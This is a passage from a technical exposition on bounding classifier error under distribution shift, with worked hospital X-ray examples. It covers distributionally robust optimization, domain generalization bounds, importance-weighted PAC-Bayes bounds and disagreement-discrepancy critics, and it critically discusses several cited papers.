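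Equal errors under both splits do not show that the data are independent. A classifier that cannot recognize patients may have the same error under both, even though its errors on images from the same patient are correlated. The sampling term should then still use the number of patients. The team can split only by groups it knows about, so images from an unrecorded technician or undetected copies of an image can still be on both sides. A split by time mixes the effects of dependence and drift, and it tests the classifier on only one possible future. If the relevant groups are whole hospitals, there may be too few to test on, which is also a problem for bounds that use no target data.

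The team can check the effective sample size more directly by measuring how much the average test loss varies between blocks. With a 4% error rate, the average of 100 independent losses has a variance of 0.04 · 0.96/100 = 0.00038. If the averages over successive blocks of 100 have a variance of 0.0038, each is about as precise as an average of 10 independent losses. This check can miss dependence that extends well beyond a block, and the variance does not determine β(a).

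### Independent examples, reused for testing

The phrase "without independence assumption" can refer to dependence between the test sample and the training data rather than dependence among examples. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, prove a rate of n^(−1/2) when the test sample is independent of the training data and a rate of n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)) when it need not be, where d_in and d_out are the input and output dimensions. In both results, the test examples are independent draws from one distribution.

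An evaluation sample that is independent of training serves as an ordinary test set. When the team may also have trained on the sample, the proof instead uses the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and its sample, so the bound converges at the slow W1 rate described in the previous section. This slower rate does not measure the effect of correlation between observations.

Nguwi and Privault's simulations had 100 inputs and one output. For n = 5,000, the faster rate, n^(−1/2), is 0.014, and the slower rate, n^(−1/101), is 0.92. The average generalization error fell roughly as n^(−0.51) when only one layer was trained and as n^(−0.54) when both were, in line with the faster rate. They did not simulate the slower bounds, which they describe as not sharp. Neither result applies to time series or to data in which patients appear more than once, because both require independent examples.

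## Bounding error when no target data exist

The mismatch terms so far came from comparing hospital A's images with images from the target. Now suppose the team must certify its classifier for hospital C, which opens next year and has no images yet. The team cannot measure the distance between A and C, so it has to assume how C relates to the hospitals it has data from. It can assume that C's distribution lies within a stated Wasserstein distance of A's. If it has data from several hospitals, it can instead assume that C comes from the same population of hospitals, or that C's distribution is close to a mixture of theirs.

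### The worst distribution within a radius

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which came up earlier for its sampling rate, starts from a stated distance. It chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions P within a radius r of the training sample Ŝ:

min over h of sup { E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)] : W1(P, Ŝ) ≤ r }

The supremum covers infinitely many distributions, but it has a dual form with a single unknown, λ. Write f(z) for the loss of h at a data point z. Under mild conditions, which Gao states,

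sup E_P[f] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/n) · Σ sup_z [ f(z) − λ · dist(z, zᵢ) ] }

One can think of λ as a price. An adversary who moves the training example zᵢ to z changes its loss from f(zᵢ) to f(z) and pays λ per unit of distance. If f is L-Lipschitz, no move is profitable at λ = L, so each inner supremum is just f(zᵢ). This proves the limit stated earlier:

worst-case loss ≤ R̂_S(h) + L · r

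With a training loss of 4%, L = 3 percentage points per unit of distance and r = 2, the expected loss is at most 10% on every distribution within the radius.

The limit is exact if the data space is unbounded and the loss keeps rising at its steepest slope arbitrarily far out. The adversary can then move a tiny share q of the data a distance r/q, which averages to r over all the data and adds q · L · r/q = L · r to the average loss. This holds for linear classifiers with the hinge or logistic loss, where L is the norm of the weight vector θ, so DRO is the same as ordinary training with a penalty of r · ‖θ‖.

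A loss between 0 and 1 cannot keep rising, so the true worst-case loss can be lower than the bound. Suppose the loss depends on one number x. It is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. All training images have x = −1. Raising an image's loss to 1 requires moving it 2 units, so with r = 0.2 the adversary can do this to only 10% of the images. The worst-case loss is therefore 10%, while L · r is 20%.

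The distance also determines which label changes the radius allows. In his examples with linear models, Gao sets the distance between data points with different labels to infinity. Every distribution within the radius then has the same share of pneumonia cases as the training sample. If that share is 5% at A and 20% at C, no radius is large enough to include C. If changing a label instead adds a finite amount κ to the distance between data points, the difference in shares alone means the radius must be at least 0.15κ to include C.

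### Choosing the radius

Practitioners often choose r by cross-validation on the training data, which shows how much robustness helps on new data from A and reveals nothing about C. Most of the theory, including Gao's result for a radius of order n^(−1/2), also concerns the source alone. For a single L-Lipschitz loss fixed in advance and data with diameter D, he obtains, with probability at least 1 − δ,

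R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + L · D · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n )

For the earlier cube with 100 dimensions and a million examples, this gives a radius of 0.0024, which is far too small for the ball around the sample to contain the source distribution. For a whole class of models, the logarithm of the class's covering number is added to ln(1/δ). For linear models with a limited weight norm and inputs whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, Gao's radius does not depend on the number of input coordinates.

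A radius this small cannot cover a real shift. If the team assumes that C is within r₀ of A, it can add the two parts:

R_C(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + L · (r₀ + ρₙ) + remainder

where ρₙ is Gao's radius and the remainder is his term of order 1/n. The value of r₀ has to come from outside A's data. The team could measure the distances between A and other hospitals and take the largest, but C may still be further away.

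If C is at distance W from the sample and W exceeds r, the guarantee weakens gradually. Take a mixture of the sample and C, with a share r/W from C. It is at distance r from the sample and W − r from C, so

R_C(h) ≤ worst-case loss within r + L · (W − r)

In the example with a limit of 10%, the limit rises to 10 + 3 · 3 = 19% if the true distance is 5 instead of 2. The team would not know this and would keep reporting 10%.

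### Whether robust training lowers the target error

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the target error of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and compare it with the target error of empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average training loss. They assume that the data are bounded, that the loss lies between 0 and a known maximum, and that one Lipschitz constant L holds for every model.

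The argument is easiest to follow with unlimited source data. Let h_S be the model with the lowest source risk, ĥ the model that DRO chooses, and Λ the most the risk of h_S can rise within radius r of the source.

1. By the mixture argument, R_T(ĥ) is at most the worst-case risk of ĥ within r, plus L · max(W − r, 0), where W is now the distance from source to target.
2. DRO minimizes the worst-case risk, so that of ĥ is no higher than that of h_S, which is R_S(h_S) + Λ.

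Together these steps give

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_S(h_S) + Λ + L · max(W − r, 0)

With finite data, the right-hand side also includes sampling terms of order n^(−1/2). The corresponding bound for ERM is R_S(h_S) + L · W. Since Λ is at most L · r, the shift term for DRO is no larger than the one for ERM when r is at most W, and it can be much smaller if h_S is less steep than L allows.

This does not show that robust methods do better than ERM, although the paper takes it as evidence that they do. Step 1 holds for any model, including h_S, which is the model ERM chooses with unlimited source data. ERM therefore satisfies the same smaller limit. The paper compares two upper limits, and the one it uses for ERM is looser than necessary.

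An example in the paper supports this reading. The loss is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and z is the data. In the source distribution, z is always 1. ERM and DRO with any radius below 1 both give x = 1, so their target errors are identical. The example also shows that the bound on ERM's target error cannot be improved in general, because here it equals the actual error for every target distribution.

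Another method, robust satisficing, gives a different solution. It allows any training loss up to a threshold and minimizes k, the rate at which the expected loss can exceed that threshold as the distribution moves away from the sample. With the threshold set 0.6 above the lowest training loss, the solution is x = 0.4.

| Target value of z | Loss of ERM and DRO | Loss of robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
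| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Robustness helps here only if the shift is large enough, so the team needs some idea of the shift before it can choose a method. Li and colleagues therefore study how partial knowledge of the shift affects that choice. If the team knows the distance to the target but not the direction, the upper limits on error favour DRO, because the team can set r to that distance. If the team knows the direction but badly underestimates the distance, the limits favour robust satisficing. For k = 0.4L, this requires the assumed distance to be at most 60% of the true one. These results also compare only upper limits, so they do not guarantee that the favoured method has the lower error.

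### Hospitals drawn from one population

Suppose the team has labelled X-rays from ten hospitals drawn independently from a population of hospitals, and hospital C will be another draw from that population. The hospitals may differ in their images and their readings. The team can use the ten hospitals to estimate how much hospitals vary, so it no longer needs a distance. This setting, with several training domains and an unseen target, is called domain generalization.

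Write R_pop(h) for the average risk of h over all hospitals in the population. With n hospitals, its gap to the training error has two parts:

R_pop(h) − R̂(h) = [R_pop(h) − average true risk at the n hospitals] + [average true risk at the n hospitals − R̂(h)]

More images per hospital shrink the second bracket but not the first, which depends only on which hospitals were sampled. Suppose a fixed classifier's error rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. Over ten hospitals, the first bracket has a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. With 6,000 images from each hospital and an average error of 8%, the second bracket's standard deviation is only about 0.1 points. The hospitals are the independent units here, as the patients were in the section on dependent data.

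Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a version that holds for every model in the class. With m examples from each of n domains and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R_pop(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2Rad_mn + 2Rad_n + 3√( ln(2/δ)/(2mn) ) + 3√( ln(2/δ)/(2n) )

Rad_k is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on k points, defined without the factor of 2 used earlier. The table gives the sum of the two square-root terms for m = 6,000 and 95% confidence. It also gives the result of applying Hoeffding's inequality to one fixed model's average losses at n hospitals that took no part in training.

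| Hospitals n | Square-root terms, all models | One fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 142 points | 38.7 points |
| 100 | 45 points | 12.2 points |
| 1,000 | 14 points | 3.9 points |

The complexity terms increase the bound further. A network that can fit any labels to ten data points has Rad_n = 1/2 for n = 10, so the 2Rad_n term alone adds 100 percentage points. The bound is therefore vacuous for neural networks trained on a handful of domains, no matter how many images each domain has.

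R_pop is also only an average, and C may be worse than average. Li, Gouk and Hospedales use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, to limit the risk at a single new domain. With probability at least 1 − κ, the risk is at most

R_pop(h) + √( (1 − κ)/κ · variance of the risk between domains )

With an average error of 8%, a standard deviation of 5 points and κ = 10%, this is 8 + 3 · 5 = 23%.

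The team can also avoid estimating a variance by testing the finished classifier at nine more hospitals from the population. The probability that C has a higher error rate than all nine is then at most 10%, because C is equally likely to have any rank among the ten.

All of this depends on C being a typical draw. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* that a probability distribution over all possible domains lacks a rigorous definition. This seems manageable, because statisticians already use distributions over distributions, such as the Dirichlet process. A more serious problem is that hospitals do not join a study at random. If the ten are large teaching hospitals and C is a rural clinic, the sampling terms hold for a population that does not include C.

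### Targets close to a mixture

A team that doubts the population can instead assume that C resembles a mixture of the training hospitals. If a share π_s of C's labelled images comes from the distribution of hospital s, then for every model

R_C(h) = Σ π_s · R_s(h) ≤ max R_s(h)

If the data at hospital C are a mixture of the data at three hospitals where the model's error rates are 4%, 9% and 12%, its error at C is at most 12%, whatever the mixture's proportions. If C's distribution is only close to such a mixture, the team adds L times the Wasserstein distance between them, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Without data from C, the team has to assume this distance too.

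Mixtures of sources can fail to cover a target whose values lie between theirs. Suppose every image has brightness 40 at one hospital and 60 at another. A third hospital, where every image has brightness 50, is not a mixture of the two, because a mixture contains only images of brightness 40 or 60. Its distance to every such mixture is 10, the same as to either hospital alone.

Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a 2019 bound by Albuquerque and co-authors for targets near a mixture of the training domains. The bound is the sum of the weighted source risk, a divergence between the target and the nearest mixture, the largest divergence between any two training domains, and a label term. If all domains share one labelling rule, the divergence between training domains is unnecessary, because the risk on a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the source risks and only the distance from the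 mixture to the target remains. The bound therefore does not establish that making the training domains look alike reduces the target error, although many authors treat the divergence between training domains as a reason to learn invariant features, meaning features whose distribution is the same in every training domain.

Domain augmentation takes the opposite approach and makes the training data more varied, for example by altering the style of images. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* aims to give credit to both in a single bound. It sorts features into three groups:

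- Invariant features have the same distribution in all training and target domains.
- Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in all training domains but a different one in some target.
- Variant features already differ between training domains.

The bound contains the weighted source risk, a label term, two terms for the variant features and one for the spurious invariant features. Aligning the training domains reduces the two variant-feature terms. More diverse training data move features from the spurious group to the variant group, where an algorithm can detect that they change. The theorem assumes that the invariant features alone determine the label and that the loss is at most a constant times the prediction error.

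The theorem does not hold as stated, though the idea behind it is plausible. The paper uses color as an example of a spurious feature. In its training data all cats are black and all dogs are white, while in the target the cats are white and the dogs are black. If cats and dogs are equally common, half of the animals are black in every domain. Color then has the same distribution everywhere and counts as an invariant feature, because the paper's definition applies to each feature separately. A classifier that uses only color makes no errors in training, and all the other terms in the bound are zero, so the bound on its target error is 0% even though it misclassifies every target image. Requiring invariant features to keep their joint distribution across domains would exclude this case.

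*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) measures how much a feature's distribution varies across the training domains and explicitly assumes that a function of this variation limits the variation across all domains. The resulting upper bound on error and a similar lower bound both depend on how much the feature's distribution varies. Both bounds also use the exact error on the training domains, so applying them to finite samples requires extra terms for sampling error.

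### How many domains any method needs

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) prove in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that the number of training domains limits every algorithm, even one with unlimited data from each domain.

One construction uses a fixed set of k inputs that all domains share. Each domain labels each input by a biased coin flip, and the learner must predict the label that is more common across domains. If the domains are hospitals, more copies of an image from the same hospital repeat the same flip, so only a new hospital adds information. Suppose 55% of hospitals would read a certain faint shadow as pneumonia. The majority label in a sample of ten hospitals would be wrong about 38% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With 1,000 hospitals, it would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

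Let b be a lower limit on how far apart the probabilities of the two labels are. For E training domains and a class whose VC dimension is at least k and at most E, some population of domains leaves every algorithm with an expected excess error of at least

c · min { (k − 1)/(E · b), √( (k − 1)/E ) }

where c is a constant and the excess is relative to the best possible classifier. If b is small, halving the excess error requires four times as many domains.

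This is a worst case over populations, so not every problem needs many domains. In the construction, hospitals disagree about labels. If they all had the same labelling rule and inputs, unlimited data from one hospital would be enough.

Wang, Wu and Zhang also varied the number of domains in ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color predicts their label more strongly in some domains than in others. In the test domain, color did not predict the label. Labels are based on the digit, but 25% are wrong, so the highest accuracy one can expect is about 75%.

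| Training domains | ERM | Invariant risk minimization | Meta-learning (MLDG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain, and MLDG treats some training domains as unseen during training. Most of the improvement for ERM came with the first ten domains. This is likely because the experiment drew the link between color and label evenly from all possible strengths in both directions. With four domains, the average link is about 14 points from balanced, so color still helps on the pooled data. With 192, it is about 2 points from balanced, so using color helps ERM little. More domains also meant more training images, but in single runs with other numbers of images per domain, accuracy still generally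 rose with the number of domains.

### DomainBed and ordinary training

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* drew attention to the question of whether special algorithms help at all. It introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image data sets with three to six domains each. An algorithm trains on all but one of a data set's domains and is tested on the one left out. Earlier papers had tuned their methods in different ways, so DomainBed applies the same tuning procedure to all of them. It also compares three ways of selecting the final model: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, on a held-out training domain, or on the test domain itself.

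No method reliably outperformed carefully tuned ERM. In the hardest ColoredMNIST test, color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. The best algorithm did no better than random guessing on this test under any of the three selection methods.

Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute these results to the small number of domains. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation, but two training domains with similar biases would also mislead a learner if the target came from a different population. A worst-case lower bound cannot show which explanation applies.

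The theory does explain why ERM is hard to beat when the domains are independent draws and the aim is a low average risk over the population. Li, Gouk and Hospedales show that, for typical model classes, the excess risk of ERM falls at a rate of 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. With many examples per domain, the 1/√n term dominates, matching the rate in the lower bound when b is small, so in the hardest populations another algorithm can improve on ERM only by a constant or logarithmic factor. A later version of their paper, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, concludes that no method can significantly beat ERM in several settings, including some that restrict how much the domains may differ.

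*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion. It gives a lower bound on the target error and finds that ERM, which minimizes the average training loss over the source domains, achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor without using the distance between source and target. The result holds only "under some conditions", which the abstract does not list, so it does not by itself justify ERM for a particular set of hospitals. The paper offers the result as an explanation for ERM's strong performance on DomainBed, a benchmark released six years earlier.

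ERM can be nearly optimal in the worst case and still be inaccurate, because the lower bound may itself be large. An algorithm that makes an extra assumption, such as that a known causal mechanism is the same at every hospital, can also do much better than ERM when that assumption is true. Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that researchers proposing a new method should either prove a faster rate or show that its models can extrapolate to new domains, which usually requires such an assumption.

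The bound derived by Li, Gouk and Hospedales penalizes complexity twice, once for the mn examples and once for the n domains, so an ERM model meant for new hospitals should be simpler than one meant for new patients at the same hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended choosing models by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. This underestimates the error at a new hospital, just as randomly splitting the images underestimates the error on new patients. Li, Gouk and Hospedales instead leave out one whole domain at a time. In their experiments with linear models on pretrained features, this selected better models for unseen domains, and those models needed stronger regularization than the ones that did best on familiar domains.

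## Calculating whole bounds for neural networks

If hospital B sends unlabelled images, the team can estimate both a mismatch term and a sampling term. Adding these to the training error should give a limit on the error at B. Few researchers have calculated this sum for a neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson examined 25 published bounds for labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound for a network.

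### Screening 25 bounds

They asked whether each bound could feasibly be calculated for a neural network, and whether all its terms could be estimated without target labels. They judged the calculation feasible for nine bounds. Most of the others contain a supremum over the model class, and an approximate search gives only a lower limit on that supremum. Only three bounds have no term that requires target labels, and those three require covariate shift and overlap. The other 22 contain the joint error or a similar quantity that can only be assumed to be small.

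The three bounds are a 2012 bound by Chao Zhang and co-authors based on integral probability metrics, the 2010 importance-weighting bound by Cortes and co-authors, and a 2016 bound by Pascal Germain and co-authors that uses β∞, the largest density ratio. The 2010 and 2012 bounds use measures of model-class complexity that nobody can compute for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore kept the way these two bounds handle the shift but replaced their sampling terms with a PAC-Bayes penalty, which compares the network's weights before and after training. For comparison, they added a 2013 bound by Germain and co-authors, although one of its terms can't be computed without target labels.

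### The four bounds without their sampling terms

Germain's two bounds use an identity about pairs of classifiers. Draw two networks at random from the posterior ρ, the distribution over trained weights. In a yes-or-no task they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right. Let d be the share of images on which they disagree and e the share on which both are wrong. Their average error rate is then

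R = ½ · d + e

Unlabelled images from B are enough to estimate d_T, but e_T requires labels. The 2016 bound, called multiplicative, replaces e_T by β∞ · e_S. The 2013 bound, called additive, compares the two hospitals part by part:

R_T ≤ R_S + ½ · |d_T − d_S| + |e_T − e_S|

Suppose the networks disagree on 2% of A's images and are both wrong on 3%, so their error at A is 4%. At B they disagree on 4% and are both wrong on 4%, so their error is 6%. With β∞ = 11 and unlimited data, the limits would be as follows.

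| Bound | Calculation | Limit on the error at B |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 + ½ · 2 + 1 | 6% |
| Importance weighting | Weighted error on A's images | 6% |
| Multiplicative | ½ · 4 + 11 · 3 | 35% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 4 + distance between the images | 4% plus the distance |

The additive bound is exact in this example only because it uses e_T, which gives the target error when added to half of d_T. The multiplicative bound is much larger because it applies the largest density ratio to every image, while importance weighting gives each image its own weight.

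### Digits and chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson tested the four bounds on two tasks they built to satisfy covariate shift and overlap. The digit task mixes MNIST with MNIST-M, a version with patches of photographs as the background. The network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The source contains 1/12 of the zeros from MNIST-M and 11/12 of those from MNIST. The MNIST-M share rises by 1/12 with each digit, up to 10/12 for the nines, and the target contains all the remaining images. A zero from MNIST-M is 11 times as common in the target as in the source, so β∞ is 11.

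The other task uses two public collections of chest X-rays. The source combines CheXpert with a fifth of ChestX-ray14, for 246,072 images in total, and the target is the remaining 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14. The network has to recognize images labelled "No Finding". β∞ is again about 11.

On each task, they trained a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds and, in most of those experiments, shrank the X-rays to 32 × 32 pixels. They assumed they knew the density ratios exactly.

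All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks when the prior did not depend on the data. With priors learned from part of the source data, some dropped below 100%, though the paper only plots the values. The additive bound was the tightest overall, but importance weighting was often nearly as tight. Importance weighting was therefore the tightest bound that a team could compute without target labels, given the density ratios. The multiplicative bound was generally larger than these two. Early in training, most of the MMD bound came from the distance between the images, which training cannot reduce.

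These results are good, but the conditions were unusually favourable, particularly for the X-rays. CheXpert images do not occur in the target, so their density ratio is zero. The weighted error on the source is therefore the error on the roughly 22,000 source images from ChestX-ray14, which are labelled examples from the target distribution. A team with such images could hold out 15,000 of them from training and use Hoeffding's inequality, which would add only 1 percentage point to the error measured on them. This would not be possible if all the team's labelled images came from hospital A.

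The bound also depends on knowing the density ratios. If the team estimated the ratio for the ChestX-ray14 images as 8 instead of 11, a network that errs on 11% of them would appear to err on 8%. Breitholtz and Johansson acknowledge that even a small error in these ratios could greatly affect the bound.

Without overlap, the paper suggests using the MMD bound, but nobody can then test the bound's smoothness assumption. Breitholtz (2023) concluded in his licentiate thesis, *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation*, that the existing literature contained no way to get tight, computable bounds for these networks when overlap fails.

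### Eleven times the penalty

The importance-weighting bound shows why the shift makes it so much harder to certify a network. With probability at least 1 − δ over m source examples,

E_ρ[R_T(h)] ≤ (1/γ) · E_ρ[weighted source error] + β∞ · ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m )

Here π and γ are the prior and the constant from the earlier PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose γ = 0.5, m = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the KL divergence is 5,000. Without any shift, β∞ is 1 and the penalty is

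(5,000 + 3.0) / (2 · 0.5 · 0.5 · 60,000) = 0.167

With β∞ = 11, the penalty is 1.83, so the bound is vacuous even if the network makes no errors. The team would need either 660,000 examples or a divergence of about 450 to bring the penalty back to 0.167.

Learning the prior from data can reduce the divergence almost to zero. Suppose the team learns the prior from 30% of the 60,000 examples and the weights have hardly moved since. With γ = 0.9 and a weighted error of 6%, the bound is then 6.7% + 0.4% = 7.1%. This is little more than the result of a weighted test on the 42,000 examples that the prior did not use. As training continues, the divergence grows and the bound rises again.

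The factor of 11 comes partly from the proof, which rescales every loss by the largest weight. In the digit task, few images have large weights. If all digits are equally common, the average squared weight is about 2.9, so by the earlier rule of thumb the 60,000 images count as about 20,000 ordinary ones, but in the penalty they count as only 5,455. Germain and co-authors also give versions of their bound that use averages of powers of the density ratio, but Breitholtz and Johansson did not test them. Such a version would probably help less for the X-rays, because the average squared weight there is also about 11.

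Certifying a trained network has become easier when there is no shift. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) divides the space of possible data into K regions and derives a bound computable from the training set for the network exactly as trained. If K grows in proportion to √n, the bound's extra terms shrink like n^(−1/4). The bound has no mismatch term, so it could certify the classifier only for hospital A.

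### Training a critic

Another approach gives up part of the proof to get a smaller limit. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the difference between how often two classifiers disagree at B and at A:

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′)

If one labelling rule y* applies at both hospitals, then R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) exactly. The team does not know y* on B's images. It therefore trains a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h on A's images and disagrees with it on B's as much as possible. The bound, which its authors call Dis², assumes that Δ is at least as large for the critic as for the true labels. With n_S images from A and n_T from B,

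R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

For 6,000 images from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.4 points. The argument for the assumption is that the true labels were not chosen to make this classifier look bad, so a critic trained to do that should make it look worse than the true labels do. This is plausible in many applications, but it is an assumption about B's labels.

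In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tested this bound and their own variant of it on ten image data sets and one collection of online comments. They restricted the critic to linear functions of either the network's features or its logits, the scores it gives each class. The table compares the resulting limits on accuracy with actual accuracy on the target. It lists domain-adversarial networks separately because their training makes source and target features similar.

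| Bound and critic's inputs | Average gap, other networks | Limits that held | Average gap, adversarial networks | Limits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², features | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points | 100% |
| Dis², logits | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 8.8 points | 75.0% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 points | 98.9% | 16.6 points | 93.3% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 7.4 points | 73.3% |

These limits were tight enough to be informative for many networks, and far more reliable than methods that estimate accuracy from the network's confidence. The best of these methods was off by only 6.6 points on average for the networks without adversarial training, but it overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases.

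With δ = 0.01, however, no more than about 1% of the limits should fail. For adversarial networks, a quarter failed when the critic used logits. This fits the earlier examples of aligned embeddings, where alignment removed the information that would have revealed the errors. A critic that uses only aligned features or logits has little chance of disagreeing at B while agreeing at A.

ODD gets its smaller limits by discouraging the critic from disagreeing on target images that resemble source images. This relies on the further assumption that, where the two distributions overlap, h makes no more errors in the target than in the source. The earlier example with two age groups violates this assumption. The classifier errs on 2% of younger and 12% of older patients, and older patients make up 20% of patients at hospital A and 60% at hospital B. Both groups occur at both hospitals, so the overlap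 covers everyone, and the classifier errs on 4% of patients at A and 8% at B. ODD's theorem would limit the error at B to 4% plus the sampling term, which is too low if the samples are large. Dis² would let the critic disagree on all the older patients, which gives a valid but loose limit of 4% + (60% − 20%) = 44%. In practice, ODD reduces the weight of target images that resemble source images instead of removing them, so its trained critic would probably still disagree on the older patients.

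Counting disagreements gives no gradient, so these methods train the critic with a smooth substitute loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimizing the existing substitutes need not maximize Δ, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. At an input x, disagreement adds T(x) to the first part of Δ and S(x) to the second, so the best critic disagrees wherever T(x) is greater than S(x). Let u be the critic's logit for h's answer minus its logit for each of the other K − 1 classes, which are equal by symmetry. With the losses as Marchant and colleagues write them, the critic minimizes

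S(x) · ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−u)) + T(x) · ln(1 + e^u)

The slope at u = 0 is T(x)/2 − S(x) · (K − 1)/K. If it is negative, the minimum lies at a positive u and the critic agrees with h. For ten classes this happens whenever S(x) exceeds 5/9 of T(x), although the critic should disagree wherever S(x) is below T(x). Suppose half of B's images lie in a region that contains 40% of A's, and S(x) = 0.8 · T(x) throughout that region. The critic agrees there, so the computed Δ is 10 points too low. With two classes the threshold is S(x) = T(x), which is correct.

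Marchant and colleagues proposed a loss without this flaw and found a larger Δ with it in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, so the earlier critics had not reached the largest disagreement in those scenarios. This does not prove that the earlier limits were false, because the true labels may be less extreme than either critic. But a smaller computed limit does not show that a method is better, because incomplete maximization can also produce one.

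### Ranking models

A bound that is too loose to certify a model could still help in choosing between models, but the evidence for this is mixed. Breitholtz and Johansson found lower bounds for the architectures that did better on the target, but they consider the comparison inconclusive. The bounds did not show when to stop training, because the KL divergence kept rising while the target error could still fall. In another experiment, ResNet50's target error seemed to fall as the X-ray images got larger, but the bound did not consistently fall with it.

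A mismatch term computed from the images alone is the same for every model, so it cannot change their ranking. To help rank models, the distance has to depend on the model, for example by comparing the features that each network extracts.

In 2021, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested such distances on about 12,000 networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained the networks by ordinary ERM on three data sets from the DomainBed benchmark, one of rotated digits and two of objects in different kinds of images. For each combination of data set and training domains, they tried 100 settings of batch size, learning rate and other training options. They used half of the target data to compute each measure and the other half to find the network's actual error.

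They calculated the bound of Ben-David and colleagues for each network's features, using either the HΔH-divergence or a simpler version based on single classifiers instead of pairs. They then used rank correlation to measure how well the bound ranked the networks by target error, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|
| Source error + HΔH-divergence + λ | 0.509 |
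| Source error + HΔH-divergence | 0.152 |
| Source error + simpler divergence + λ | 0.215 |
| Source error + simpler divergence | 0.027 |
| Source error alone | 0.712 |
| Entropy of predictions on the target | 0.734 |

In practice only the versions without λ are available, and they hardly ranked the networks. Source error alone ranked them much better, so adding the divergence made the ranking worse.

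The joint error was small for these networks. Most of the bound's looseness came from the divergence, which was large even when the networks did well on the target. Vedantam and colleagues explain this with points in a plane. Suppose the vertical coordinate determines the label and the distribution of the horizontal coordinate differs between source and target. A linear classifier can then separate the two domains perfectly, so the divergence is at its maximum, but a classifier that uses only the vertical coordinate makes no errors in either domain.

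Tighter bounds did not necessarily rank better. One version of the HΔH bound was very tight on the rotated digits, but its correlation there was only 0.422, compared with 0.567 on one of the object collections.

The distances did contain some information about the target error. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted separate weights for source error and HΔH-divergence in each target environment, the correlation rose to 0.772. With the maximum mean discrepancy instead of the divergence, it was 0.829. One set of weights for all environments gave only 0.336 and 0.560. The weight on the distance therefore has to change from target to target, and fitting it requires target labels, whereas a bound keeps the weight fixed.

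The entropy of a network's predictions, which is high when the network spreads probability across many classes, did slightly better than source error overall. It did better on the rotated digits (0.853 against 0.744) but worse on both object collections. Entropy also doesn't bound the error, because a network can assign high probability to the wrong class.

### Ranking targets

When a team has one trained classifier and wants to compare several hospitals where it could be used, source error doesn't help, because it is the same for every hospital. The comparison then depends entirely on each hospital's distance from the source. Vedantam and colleagues give an example in which networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees do better at 15 degrees than at 0, a difference that can't be predicted from their source error.

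*Wireless Dataset Similarity* (2026) describes a direct test of distances between data sets from radio networks. For many pairs of data sets, the test correlates the distance with how much worse a model trained on the source performs on the target than a model trained on the target itself. This comparison is useful because a target can be difficult for every model, and a distance from the source should not have to predict that difficulty.

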